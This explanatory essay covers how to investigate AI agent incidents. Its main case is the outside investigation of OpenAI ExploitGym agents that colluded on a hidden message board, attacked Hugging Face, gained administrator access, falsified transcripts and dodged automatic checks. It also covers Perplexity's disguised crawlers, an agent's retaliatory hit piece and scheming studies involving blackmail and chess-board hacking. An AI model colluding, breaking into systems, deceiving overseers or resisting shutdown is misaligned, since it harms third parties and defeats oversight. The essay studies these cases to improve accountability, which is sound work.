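The agents also have to cooperate. An evaluator who arrives after an incident cannot use the method if the operator never installed any keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all the experimental evidence in *Auditable Agents* comes from tools they built themselves.

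Even when it works, the method recovers only who wrote which part of the text and in what order. Nian and colleagues stress that it can't repair an altered record or check whether an agent followed a policy, and that no analysis can restore a detail that left no trace in the surviving record. If the shop had used one agent to make the refund and another to write the report, the keys might show that the second agent wrote "Refund of $80 issued". The auditor would still need the payment account to find out that the buyer received $160.

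## What did outside investigators establish about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face?

Dai and colleagues could mark each reader's answers because they knew which of their records were false, but investigators of a real incident have no known answers to check against. In the summer of 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face, using records that OpenAI held and had partly chosen for them.

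From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied software packages. By 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in, and they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly on 11 July, hoping among other things to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

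The agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They didn't submit calculated flags because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed this way.

### Seven questions and a window

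On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the intruders had got.

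OpenAI also set the start and end dates of the window. It said an agent first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's account supports the end date. The investigators could not check the start date because doing so was also out of scope.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which it used to analyse the transcripts.

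The private version of the investigators' report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI used its right to remove non-public information to limit the public version to thirty. Where OpenAI removed something, it and the investigators looked for wording that would tell readers about the gap. The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers have to take their word for this, but they learn more than they would from a silent deletion.

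OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's account and did not check its claims. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its account, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent inquiries.

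### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The original plan was a single two-day visit. An appendix to the report shows how much the investigators would have missed if they had stopped after that visit.

| Visit | Records | State of the findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then some 200 more; part of the message board, then all of it | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full board | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but no clear idea of how sophisticated their cooperation was |
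| 15–16 August | An overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, making about 1,300 in all | A history of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

The full board contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files among them. They received the complete set late on the last day of the first visit, so they had very little time to use it.

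The investigators' only transcripts were the 285 from OpenAI's search for signs of intrusion. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but also offered to proceed with what they had if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because, it said, collecting the rest would take substantial extra time.

To estimate how much of the activity was missing from their transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board during the second visit. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them. After allowing for matches it had missed, it estimated that the transcripts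 covered roughly 30% of the activity.

The investigators had therefore written two drafts with access to less than a third of the relevant activity. Only the board, a separate record of some of the same actions, could show this. OpenAI sent them its result on 12 August and invited them to return and work on a larger set.

The new set contained every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that came from the two models involved and mentioned the main message board's address. This rule included agents that had contact with the board whether or not they did anything wrong afterwards, so the investigators could calculate what share joined the attack. Over the whole week, about 700 of 1,200 agents joined. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

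Some earlier readings were wrong. The investigators at first took PHASEONE, a word that appeared often on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that the report calls PHASEONE[big], which had handed out hundreds of assignments and coordinated much of the research into cheating. Until then, they had also been unsure whether each name on the board always belonged to the same agent. With nearly all the transcripts, they could trace messages to their writers and confirm that it usually did.

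The investigators discovered equally late that agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts, because an earlier search for deception had missed those passages. If the investigation had ended after two days, its report would have overstated how trustworthy the transcripts were.

### Tracing a hundred messages

On the third visit, the investigators repeated the tracing test with the larger set. They drew another 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files. For each one, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that wrote it.

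The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message, or the script that had sent it, but not the action itself. Some of these messages came after the agent's transcript had stopped, in one case by two hours. Two fell in stretches that were lost when an agent's working environment reset to an earlier state. The same agent had written both, and it remarked in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending. One message could not be matched to any agent. (The report's table of outcomes adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.)

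From these results, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, because 99 of the 100 messages came from them. They also concluded that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of that activity, because some had gaps or ended early. An investigator could therefore be almost certain of having an agent's transcript and still be missing the part in which it did something important.

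Both percentages are slightly uncertain. Allowing for chance alone, 99 matches in 100 could reflect a true share from 94.6% to 99.8%, and 93 in 100 could reflect a share from 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how often working environments reset and for how long, suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the tracing test. However, the first calculation gave 7.5%, and OpenAI redacted the investigators' reasons for lowering it, so nobody else can check the adjustment.

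The sample of 100 messages is also a weak test of whether the dataset includes agents that read the board and joined the attack but wrote almost nothing. An agent that sent 500 messages was far more likely to appear in the sample than one that sent two. The search rule should still have caught most of the agents that wrote little, since it looked for any mention of the board's address.

The test also cannot detect messages that were never on the board. Agents communicated through other parts of the package server and through outside services too. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the server. The investigators thought this was consistent with what they had seen, but they did not examine the estimate carefully.

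Deleted messages are another possible gap. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete entries but never saw one succeed. However, by 19 July agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran the board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. An agent could have changed it on that last day, and the investigators had no transcripts from then to check. They considered such a change unlikely, partly because agents had little reason to make one.

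The investigators could check the transcripts against the board only where an agent had written a message. For the rest, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had removed nothing, and on having noticed no sign of removal. The test is good evidence that OpenAI did not withhold many relevant transcripts, but it would not have detected a careful deletion of a few passages.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as research assistant

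Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to read 1,300 transcripts, even if each were only two million tokens long. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

The investigators put twelve questions to the whole set of transcripts, including whether there were signs that an agent had attacked Hugging Face and whether any agent had tried to warn a human. For each section of a transcript, Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked what they could by hand and read many messages and passages themselves. But the analysis ran to well over a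 thousand pages, and for several questions they did not have time to read much of it.

The agents made some bad mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified passages missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, so the true share is probably somewhat above 7%.

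Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was analyzing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

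A credulous reader can still count the agents that attacked Hugging Face reasonably well, because the attack involved specific actions that are hard to explain away. Such a reader is much less reliable at judging whether an agent meant to deceive anyone, so the report's more reassuring findings about deception deserve more doubt than its count of attackers.

Sol had also carried out about 5% of the activity in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it could have misled them on purpose and that they might not have noticed. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the team does not believe Sol misled them on purpose but has no way to confirm that it didn't.

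A second model from a different family would have been a useful check on Sol's labels. Sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor was probably not an option, but OpenAI could have run a publicly available model on its own computers. That model might have made similar mistakes, as AI judges often do, but it would have had no connection with the agents under investigation. Comparing the two models' labels on even a few hundred passages would have given some idea of how much the results depended on Sol.

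The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. They also say that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both claims are plausible. The practical alternative in that time was to read a few dozen transcripts closely, which would have missed most of the history of how the agents organised themselves.

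### How firm are the seven answers?

| Question | The investigators' answer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model (about 95% of the activity) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Well supported, though the shares are estimates |
| What were their instructions? | ExploitGym tasks, with a rule to use only the specified flaw | Well supported |
| What happened, in what order? | Agents set up the main board on 8 July and attacked on 11 July; most had stopped by the 13th | Well supported in outline; exact times are estimates |
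| How did they reason? | Most wanted to know how the test was scored, and they often recognised that the attack was out of bounds | Estimated, mostly from AI labels |
| Did they hide their actions? | They often tried to get past automatic checks but rarely tried to deceive people | Well supported that both happened; "rarely" is uncertain |
| Did they work together? | Yes, on a large scale | Well supported |
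| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many tasks were impossible | Plausible, but no experiment tested it |

The evidence for cooperation is the strongest in the report. It comes from the board and the transcripts, which were written by different systems and matched almost everywhere in the tracing test. It also depends little on interpreting the agents' motives. An agent posted a method on the board, others announced that they were trying it, and their transcripts show them doing so. OpenAI held both records and could in theory have altered them, but it is hard to see why a company would invent evidence that its agents had conspired to break into another business.

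The order of events is also well established, but the transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to estimate those times. They used the times that agents had seen in tools' replies to estimate when the actions in between took place. To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them from the ones around them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. This test was easier than the real task because known times tend to come in clusters. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes.

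The agents' raw reasoning showed that many of them already believed their tasks had no solution and wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected earlier accounts of their motive. In July, The Decoder had reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Anyone who had only Hugging Face's logs could reasonably have concluded the same, because the logs showed agents going after private datasets.

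The supporting figures are rough, however. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and labelled each with one or more motives. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels closely, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The scorer was probably the main target, but many agents seem to have wanted whatever they could find.

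There is clear evidence that some agents knew the attack was wrong. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One passage isn't enough to tell how common this was, and the investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question. The share of agents that knew could easily be somewhat different among the other 1,270 or so.

The investigators searched every transcript for attempts to alert a human. They found between three and six agents that had considered doing so, and none that did. A few agents instead raised their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. The search may have missed cases, so the exact number is uncertain, but only a large error would change the conclusion that warning people was very unusual.

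The investigators' explanation of how the test contributed is plausible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for other ways to pass, and searching for other versions of the software would lead it to the package server and then to the board. But nobody reran the agents on the test without impossible tasks, and they might also have found the board and cooperated on tasks that were hard but solvable.

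Some questions remained open even within the window. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think some outside process shut them down but don't know what it was. The attack had therefore lost most of its force before Hugging Face locked the agents out, and the investigators can't tell from the record how far it would have gone if those agents had kept running. Nor can they tell what, if anything, the agents did with the administrator access to OpenAI's package server that they gained on 13 July.

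### Was the investigation independent?

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and limited it to a single week, and concludes that the findings may be incomplete. The official window was two and a half weeks, but the criticism is fair in practice because almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and they had only OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps took place between 26 June and 6 July, when the message board was wiped.

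The window also excluded the start and end of the agents' activity. In that one early transcript, from 26 June, an agent finds a message board that other agents are already using. OpenAI has said in a public talk that its agents had been using such boards in training since May, but the investigators could not examine how the practice started or why it continued. Agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July, which was also out of scope, so the most detailed account of the most serious breach of those systems is OpenAI's own. OpenAI's report covers the full two months, according to The Indian Express, but in less depth.

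A more basic objection is that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation chooses the dates, approves the questions and can edit the result. The investigators also need the company's goodwill to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, explaining that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. They knew a damaging report might make developers less willing to let outsiders in, and they say this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their claims.

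This admission is unusually frank. Pressure to stay on good terms with OpenAI would lead the investigators to soften or omit criticism, rather than invent embarrassing findings such as the 700 attackers. Those findings are therefore more credible because they were published despite the pressure. The investigators may have omitted or understated other problems, and readers cannot tell how often that happened.

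The investigators call the exercise an "excellent precedent", with some justification. OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit if it had wanted only a favourable headline, but it invited them back twice. It also provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts, repeated the test that had exposed the gaps in its first selection, and confirmed the unflattering result.

But every improvement to the investigation depended on a decision by OpenAI. The company could have refused the third visit, and the public would then have had a report based on about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigation sets a good precedent for what investigators can do with access, but a poor one for how they get it, because another developer could follow the same process and allow only the first two days.

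### What METR had asked for

In July, before the investigation began, METR proposed how incidents like this should be investigated. According to The Decoder's summary, companies should track incidents in which agents defy their users' or developers' intentions and commission deeper investigations of the worst ones. Independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them in depth.

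METR asked which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also asked whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would work.

The Hugging Face investigation covered much of the first group and almost none of the second. Six of its seven questions closely resemble questions in METR's proposal. Wijk and colleagues list three topics that the investigation left out: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other conditions, and how the behaviour arose in training. The first omission is particularly noticeable because, according to The Decoder, METR's May report had already documented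 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

The access also fell short of METR's list.

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the activity |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts with a bit over 90% of the board activity for one week |
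| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes (helpful but not essential) | None |

METR had accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face report is a good example of the narrower kind. Less than two months after the attack, in a week when OpenAI's own understanding was still changing, it established what the agents did.

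More transcripts would not show what the main model's agents would have done with a solvable task, a stricter instruction or a chance to do greater harm. Testing that requires access to the model, which the investigators did not have. OpenAI says it has "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access, which is not the same as deleting it. A later investigation could still run those tests if OpenAI agreed to restore the model.

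## When does "you saw only part of it" defeat a finding?

A missing record defeats a finding only if it could plausibly contain something that changes the verdict. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw almost nothing from before 7 July, so critics could fairly call their findings incomplete. But nothing that happened in June could change the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack in July.

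Suppose a journalist sees two $80 refunds on the buyer's bank statement and reports that the kettle shop's agent refunded one order twice. The shop replies that the journalist hasn't seen the whole record. This is true, but it is no reason to doubt the report. If the shop adds that the second refund was for a toaster the buyer had also returned, that is a reason for doubt, because the explanation fits the bank statement and would make the report false. The shop can then prove it by producing the toaster order.

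A reply can defeat a finding without proving it false, by showing that the same record fits another plausible explanation. The claim then can't be decided from that record. Someone who replies without offering such an explanation only shifts the burden of proof, asking the outside evaluator for more evidence while supplying none. Most replies take one of six forms.

| Reply | Good objection when | Only shifts the burden when | Record that would settle it |
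|---|---|---|---|
| Context is missing | The finding concerns a cause or an overall pattern, and the missing part could reverse it | The finding is that one event happened, and the reply doesn't dispute it | The full transcript of the same run or conversation |
| You picked the examples | The finding is about how often something happens | The finding is that it happened at least once | A count of all runs and a random sample of them |
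| Somebody else did it | Another party could have left the same traces | The reply names nobody, or gives no reason to suspect them | Logs from the accounts and services involved |
| The test caused it | The finding is a prediction about ordinary use | The finding is only that the model can do it | Runs without the suspected feature of the test |
| Nobody can reproduce it | Others have tried often enough with the same model and conditions | The model or the conditions have changed | The saved starting state and the number of attempts |
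| The record is false | An interested party wrote the only copy | An independent record matches it | A copy that someone else made at the time |

Many findings combine several claims, so a reply may defeat one of them and leave the others standing.

### Whose traffic was it?

In August 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for millions of sites, accused the AI answer engine Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity was still getting their content after they had barred it in this file and blocked its declared crawlers.

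Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test on newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed. Cloudflare barred all bots from the domains in robots.txt, then asked Perplexity what was on them. Perplexity answered in detail. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, it saw requests from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser, at internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped. Across its network, Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to the disguised crawler.

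Perplexity replied that most of this traffic was not its own. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, the company said Cloudflare had probably mistaken traffic from Browserbase, which runs web browsers in the cloud for other companies' software, for Perplexity's. Perplexity claimed to send fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, and suggested that Cloudflare might simply have wanted publicity.

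If Perplexity is right, it accounted for at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to it. This is a good objection to the traffic figure, because Cloudflare could see requests arriving at its customers' sites but had to infer who was behind them. Cloudflare describes its method only as a combination of machine learning and network signals. Browserbase's records of its customers' requests would settle the matter. In *Billions of agents, one internet*, Browserbase discusses how to separate good bots from bad ones and mentions both companies, but does not say whose traffic it was.

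The objection does not affect the test on the new domains. Perplexity's answers described what was on those sites, so it must have obtained the pages, whoever ran the browser. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports a second defence from Perplexity, that its software fetches pages because users ask about them and so isn't crawling in the usual sense. That defence concerns whether robots.txt should apply to AI assistants. It doesn't explain the disguise, and ChatGPT was also answering a user's question when it stopped.

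Perplexity nevertheless called the errors in Cloudflare's analysis "disqualifying", as Slashdot's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare's Accusations of 'Stealth' AI Scraping Are Based On Embarrassing* reports. Roger Montti of the trade publication Search Engine Journal thought Perplexity had made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic. A badly inflated traffic figure would be a reason to distrust Cloudflare's other estimates, but the test on the new domains doesn't rely on them. The companies didn't resolve their dispute over the figure. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and started blocking the disguised crawler.

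Cloudflare predicted that Perplexity's behaviour would almost certainly change once the findings were public. The prediction is plausible, but it makes the findings hard to disprove with a later test. If Perplexity obeys robots.txt in a repeat of the test today, it may have changed its software or may never have broken the rules. Only records from before publication can show which.

### Did a person tell it to?

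In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character.

Shambaugh describes the case in a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and calls the agent autonomous. Some readers suspected a person had told it what to do. One of them, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argued that nobody could know whether the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt.

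That was a good objection, because outsiders had only the agent's blog and its activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. Shambaugh plotted this activity and found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The agent published the attack eight hours in. The pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it would look the same if the operator had sent one message telling the agent to retaliate.

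The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator said they had mostly left the agent alone, sent it short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", and neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the instruction "Don't stand down".

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent. His evidence includes the speed of the research and writing, the machine-like style, and the apostrophes, which were straight in the agent's posts and curly in the operator's. Most of this is evidence against a human author, but it does little to show whether the agent acted alone or followed orders, because it would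 write quickly and in the same style either way.

Shambaugh's other evidence is more relevant but fairly weak. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. But the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part and could have invented the personality file. Odds of 75% are a reasonable personal judgement, but we can't tell from the record whether anyone directed the attack.

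The operator's messages from before the attack would help settle it, as would dated versions of the personality file, which both the operator and the agent could edit. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" was added to the file. An investigator would also want copies of the messages from someone other than the operator. The companies that supply AI models could normally provide any they had kept, but the operator switched between several suppliers so that none would have a complete record.

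Shambaugh argues that it matters little to the public whether the operator ordered the attack, because easy, untraceable harassment is a danger either way. He is right about the danger, but the answer matters more to anyone trying to prevent another attack. If the operator ordered it, the main problem is a person misusing a tool, but if not, a few lines of plain English about having strong opinions were enough to set it off.

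The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent is no longer active on GitHub. The AI Incident Database lists the case as something the agent "Allegedly" did (*Report 6894*, 2026).

In its coverage, the news site Ars Technica published quotes from Shambaugh that it later admitted AI had fabricated. Before the admission, one of Shambaugh's readers wondered whether he had edited his post after the journalists quoted it. A dated copy of the original post would have answered that question even if Ars Technica had stood by its story.

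### What would the whole conversation show?

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the family alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant over a few months and thousands of chats. OpenAI replied in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". ChatGPT is a chatbot in this case, not an agent, but agent developers could make the same kind of reply.

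Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. The company said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death.

The missing context clearly matters to the question of cause, and it also matters to sweeping descriptions of the chats. PolitiFact quotes a lawyer for the family saying that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". If the transcripts contain a hundred messages urging him to get help, that description is too broad. But those messages wouldn't refute the narrower claim that ChatGPT wrote the passages in the complaint, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still write something harmful.

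OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is also hard to judge without knowing how many times Adam expressed distress and what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time. The complete transcripts would show both, but they couldn't establish on their own what caused his death, because they record only one part of his life. That limit applies to OpenAI's claim about a "full reading" as much as to the family's allegations.

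OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, so the judge could read them but the public couldn't. On 17 December 2025, the company reported that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed, and said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The family's willingness to release the rest makes it less likely that they chose their excerpts to hide the context.

### Does a contrived test prove anything?

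A common criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have, is that the tests cause the reported behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), which came from within the UK AI Security Institute, makes this criticism in detail. It compares research on scheming to experiments in the 1960s and 1970s that tried to teach apes language.

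In one famous piece of evidence from those experiments, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

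Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerates its results. One anecdote comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model pretended to be blind to get a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA. People who retell the story rarely mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The missing context is a serious objection here because the prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

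A study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, illustrates the problem with controls. Researchers told some models to answer dangerous questions incorrectly and others to answer them correctly. The first group gave more wrong answers, as any models that follow instructions would. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about models that receive conflicting orders about shutting down. Nobody would treat the same wavering between two dessert recommendations as evidence that a model threatens humanity.

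Critics don't reject every result. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong opponent, and the critics accept that this was hacking. But they object that the researchers' definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just be bad chess.

David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, went much further than the critique of AI scheming evaluations by Summerfield and colleagues. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, he claimed the critique showed that these evaluations rest on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Summerfield and colleagues say their criticisms don't apply to every paper, and they want more rigorous research because they take the risks seriously. They also selected their examples, so the examples can't establish what share of the field is unsound.

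Researchers replied that a demonstration is meant to show that something is possible, not how often it happens. The dispute centred on an Anthropic study that gave models access to fictional emails revealing that an employee planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the researchers had closed off milder options one by one, for example by putting the chief executive on a plane so that the model couldn't appeal to him. But Lynch said the model could always have accepted its replacement, and nobody told it to choose blackmail. Evan Hubinger, another researcher on the study, pointed out that Anthropic had presented it as a stress test from the start.

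This reply is sound but limited. The study refutes the claim that these models would never blackmail anyone, and the contrived setting doesn't change that. But the study doesn't estimate how often they would do so in ordinary use, so headlines implying that they did it habitually were wrong. Ablations can show how much the setting contributed. For example, removing one instruction made Claude Opus 4.1 much less likely to blackmail anyone.

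Calling a result an existence proof doesn't answer every objection. Summerfield and colleagues compare a single strange output to a tennis player's call that a good serve was out. The player may have cheated or may have misjudged the ball, and only a repeated pattern would distinguish the two. A demonstration is therefore much more useful if the researchers report how many attempts they made and how often the behaviour recurred.

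Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, thinks the field will keep needing quick exploration as well as careful experiments because models change so fast. The critics partly agree, but believe the field now puts too much weight on speed. The attack on Hugging Face a year later weakened the broadest form of their objection. The impossible tasks in OpenAI's test may have encouraged that attack, but no researcher was trying to provoke it.

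### When one side has the whole record

Perplexity, OpenAI and MJ Rathbun's operator all had records that the public lacked. A party in that position can easily call an excerpt misleading without releasing the rest, and outsiders can't rebut the claim. Perplexity's figure of 45,000 requests a day is no better as evidence than a bare denial if nobody else can check it, though it sounds more convincing. OpenAI's reply in the Raine case is stronger because the company gave the transcripts to a court that could compare them with its claims.

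Matthew Raine, Adam's father, objects to this kind of control over evidence. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2025), he argues that no company should be able to use fine print to hide evidence of harm to children.

Developers often have good reasons to withhold records, though. Conversations contain private information, and Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who allege that OpenAI let outside companies review chats without users' consent. A developer that published customers' transcripts to answer a critic could expect similar lawsuits. Transcripts of agents breaking into systems may contain working attack methods or stolen passwords, and prompts may contain trade secrets. The accuser can have similar reasons, since Cloudflare would have helped others avoid detection if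 it had published exactly how it recognised the disguised crawler.

These are reasons not to publish everything, but they rarely justify keeping the relevant records from every outsider. A developer can remove names, release the messages on either side of an excerpt, or let an evaluator read the full transcript under a confidentiality agreement. Perplexity could have asked Browserbase to confirm its daily total to a third party without revealing which pages its users had asked about. When a developer says the missing records would clear it, outsiders should give that claim more weight if the developer lets someone independent check the records.

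### How to report a finding so that it survives

The best protection against this objection is a narrow claim. Cloudflare could have defended its test on the new domains more easily if it had separated that finding from its estimate of total traffic. The claim that Perplexity described pages on sites that barred all bots needs much less evidence than the claim that it sends millions of disguised requests a day. Similarly, Shambaugh's safest claim was that an agent's account had published an attack on him. Establishing whether anyone had told the agent to do it required different records.

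Outsiders should also publish which records they searched, what they searched for, and how many matches they left out. Someone who quotes twelve chats should say whether they came from 50 chats or 5,000 and explain why they chose those twelve. For an experiment, they should report the number of attempts, including the ones in which nothing happened. This won't make a selected set representative, but it lets readers see which claims the selection can support.

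The report should name any missing record that could change the verdict, because a general warning that the evidence is incomplete doesn't help the reader much. Shambaugh, for example, wrote that he had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub and asked for the history of its personality file. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack (2026) also lists its dates and exclusions near the beginning.

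Before publishing, the outsider should send the other party the exact claim, request the missing records and set a reasonable deadline. The other party may have a simple explanation, and correcting an error before publication is much easier than retracting it later. If the other party refuses, the report should include its reasons. Someone who offers records anonymously should have to prove where they came from. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which an impostor couldn't access.

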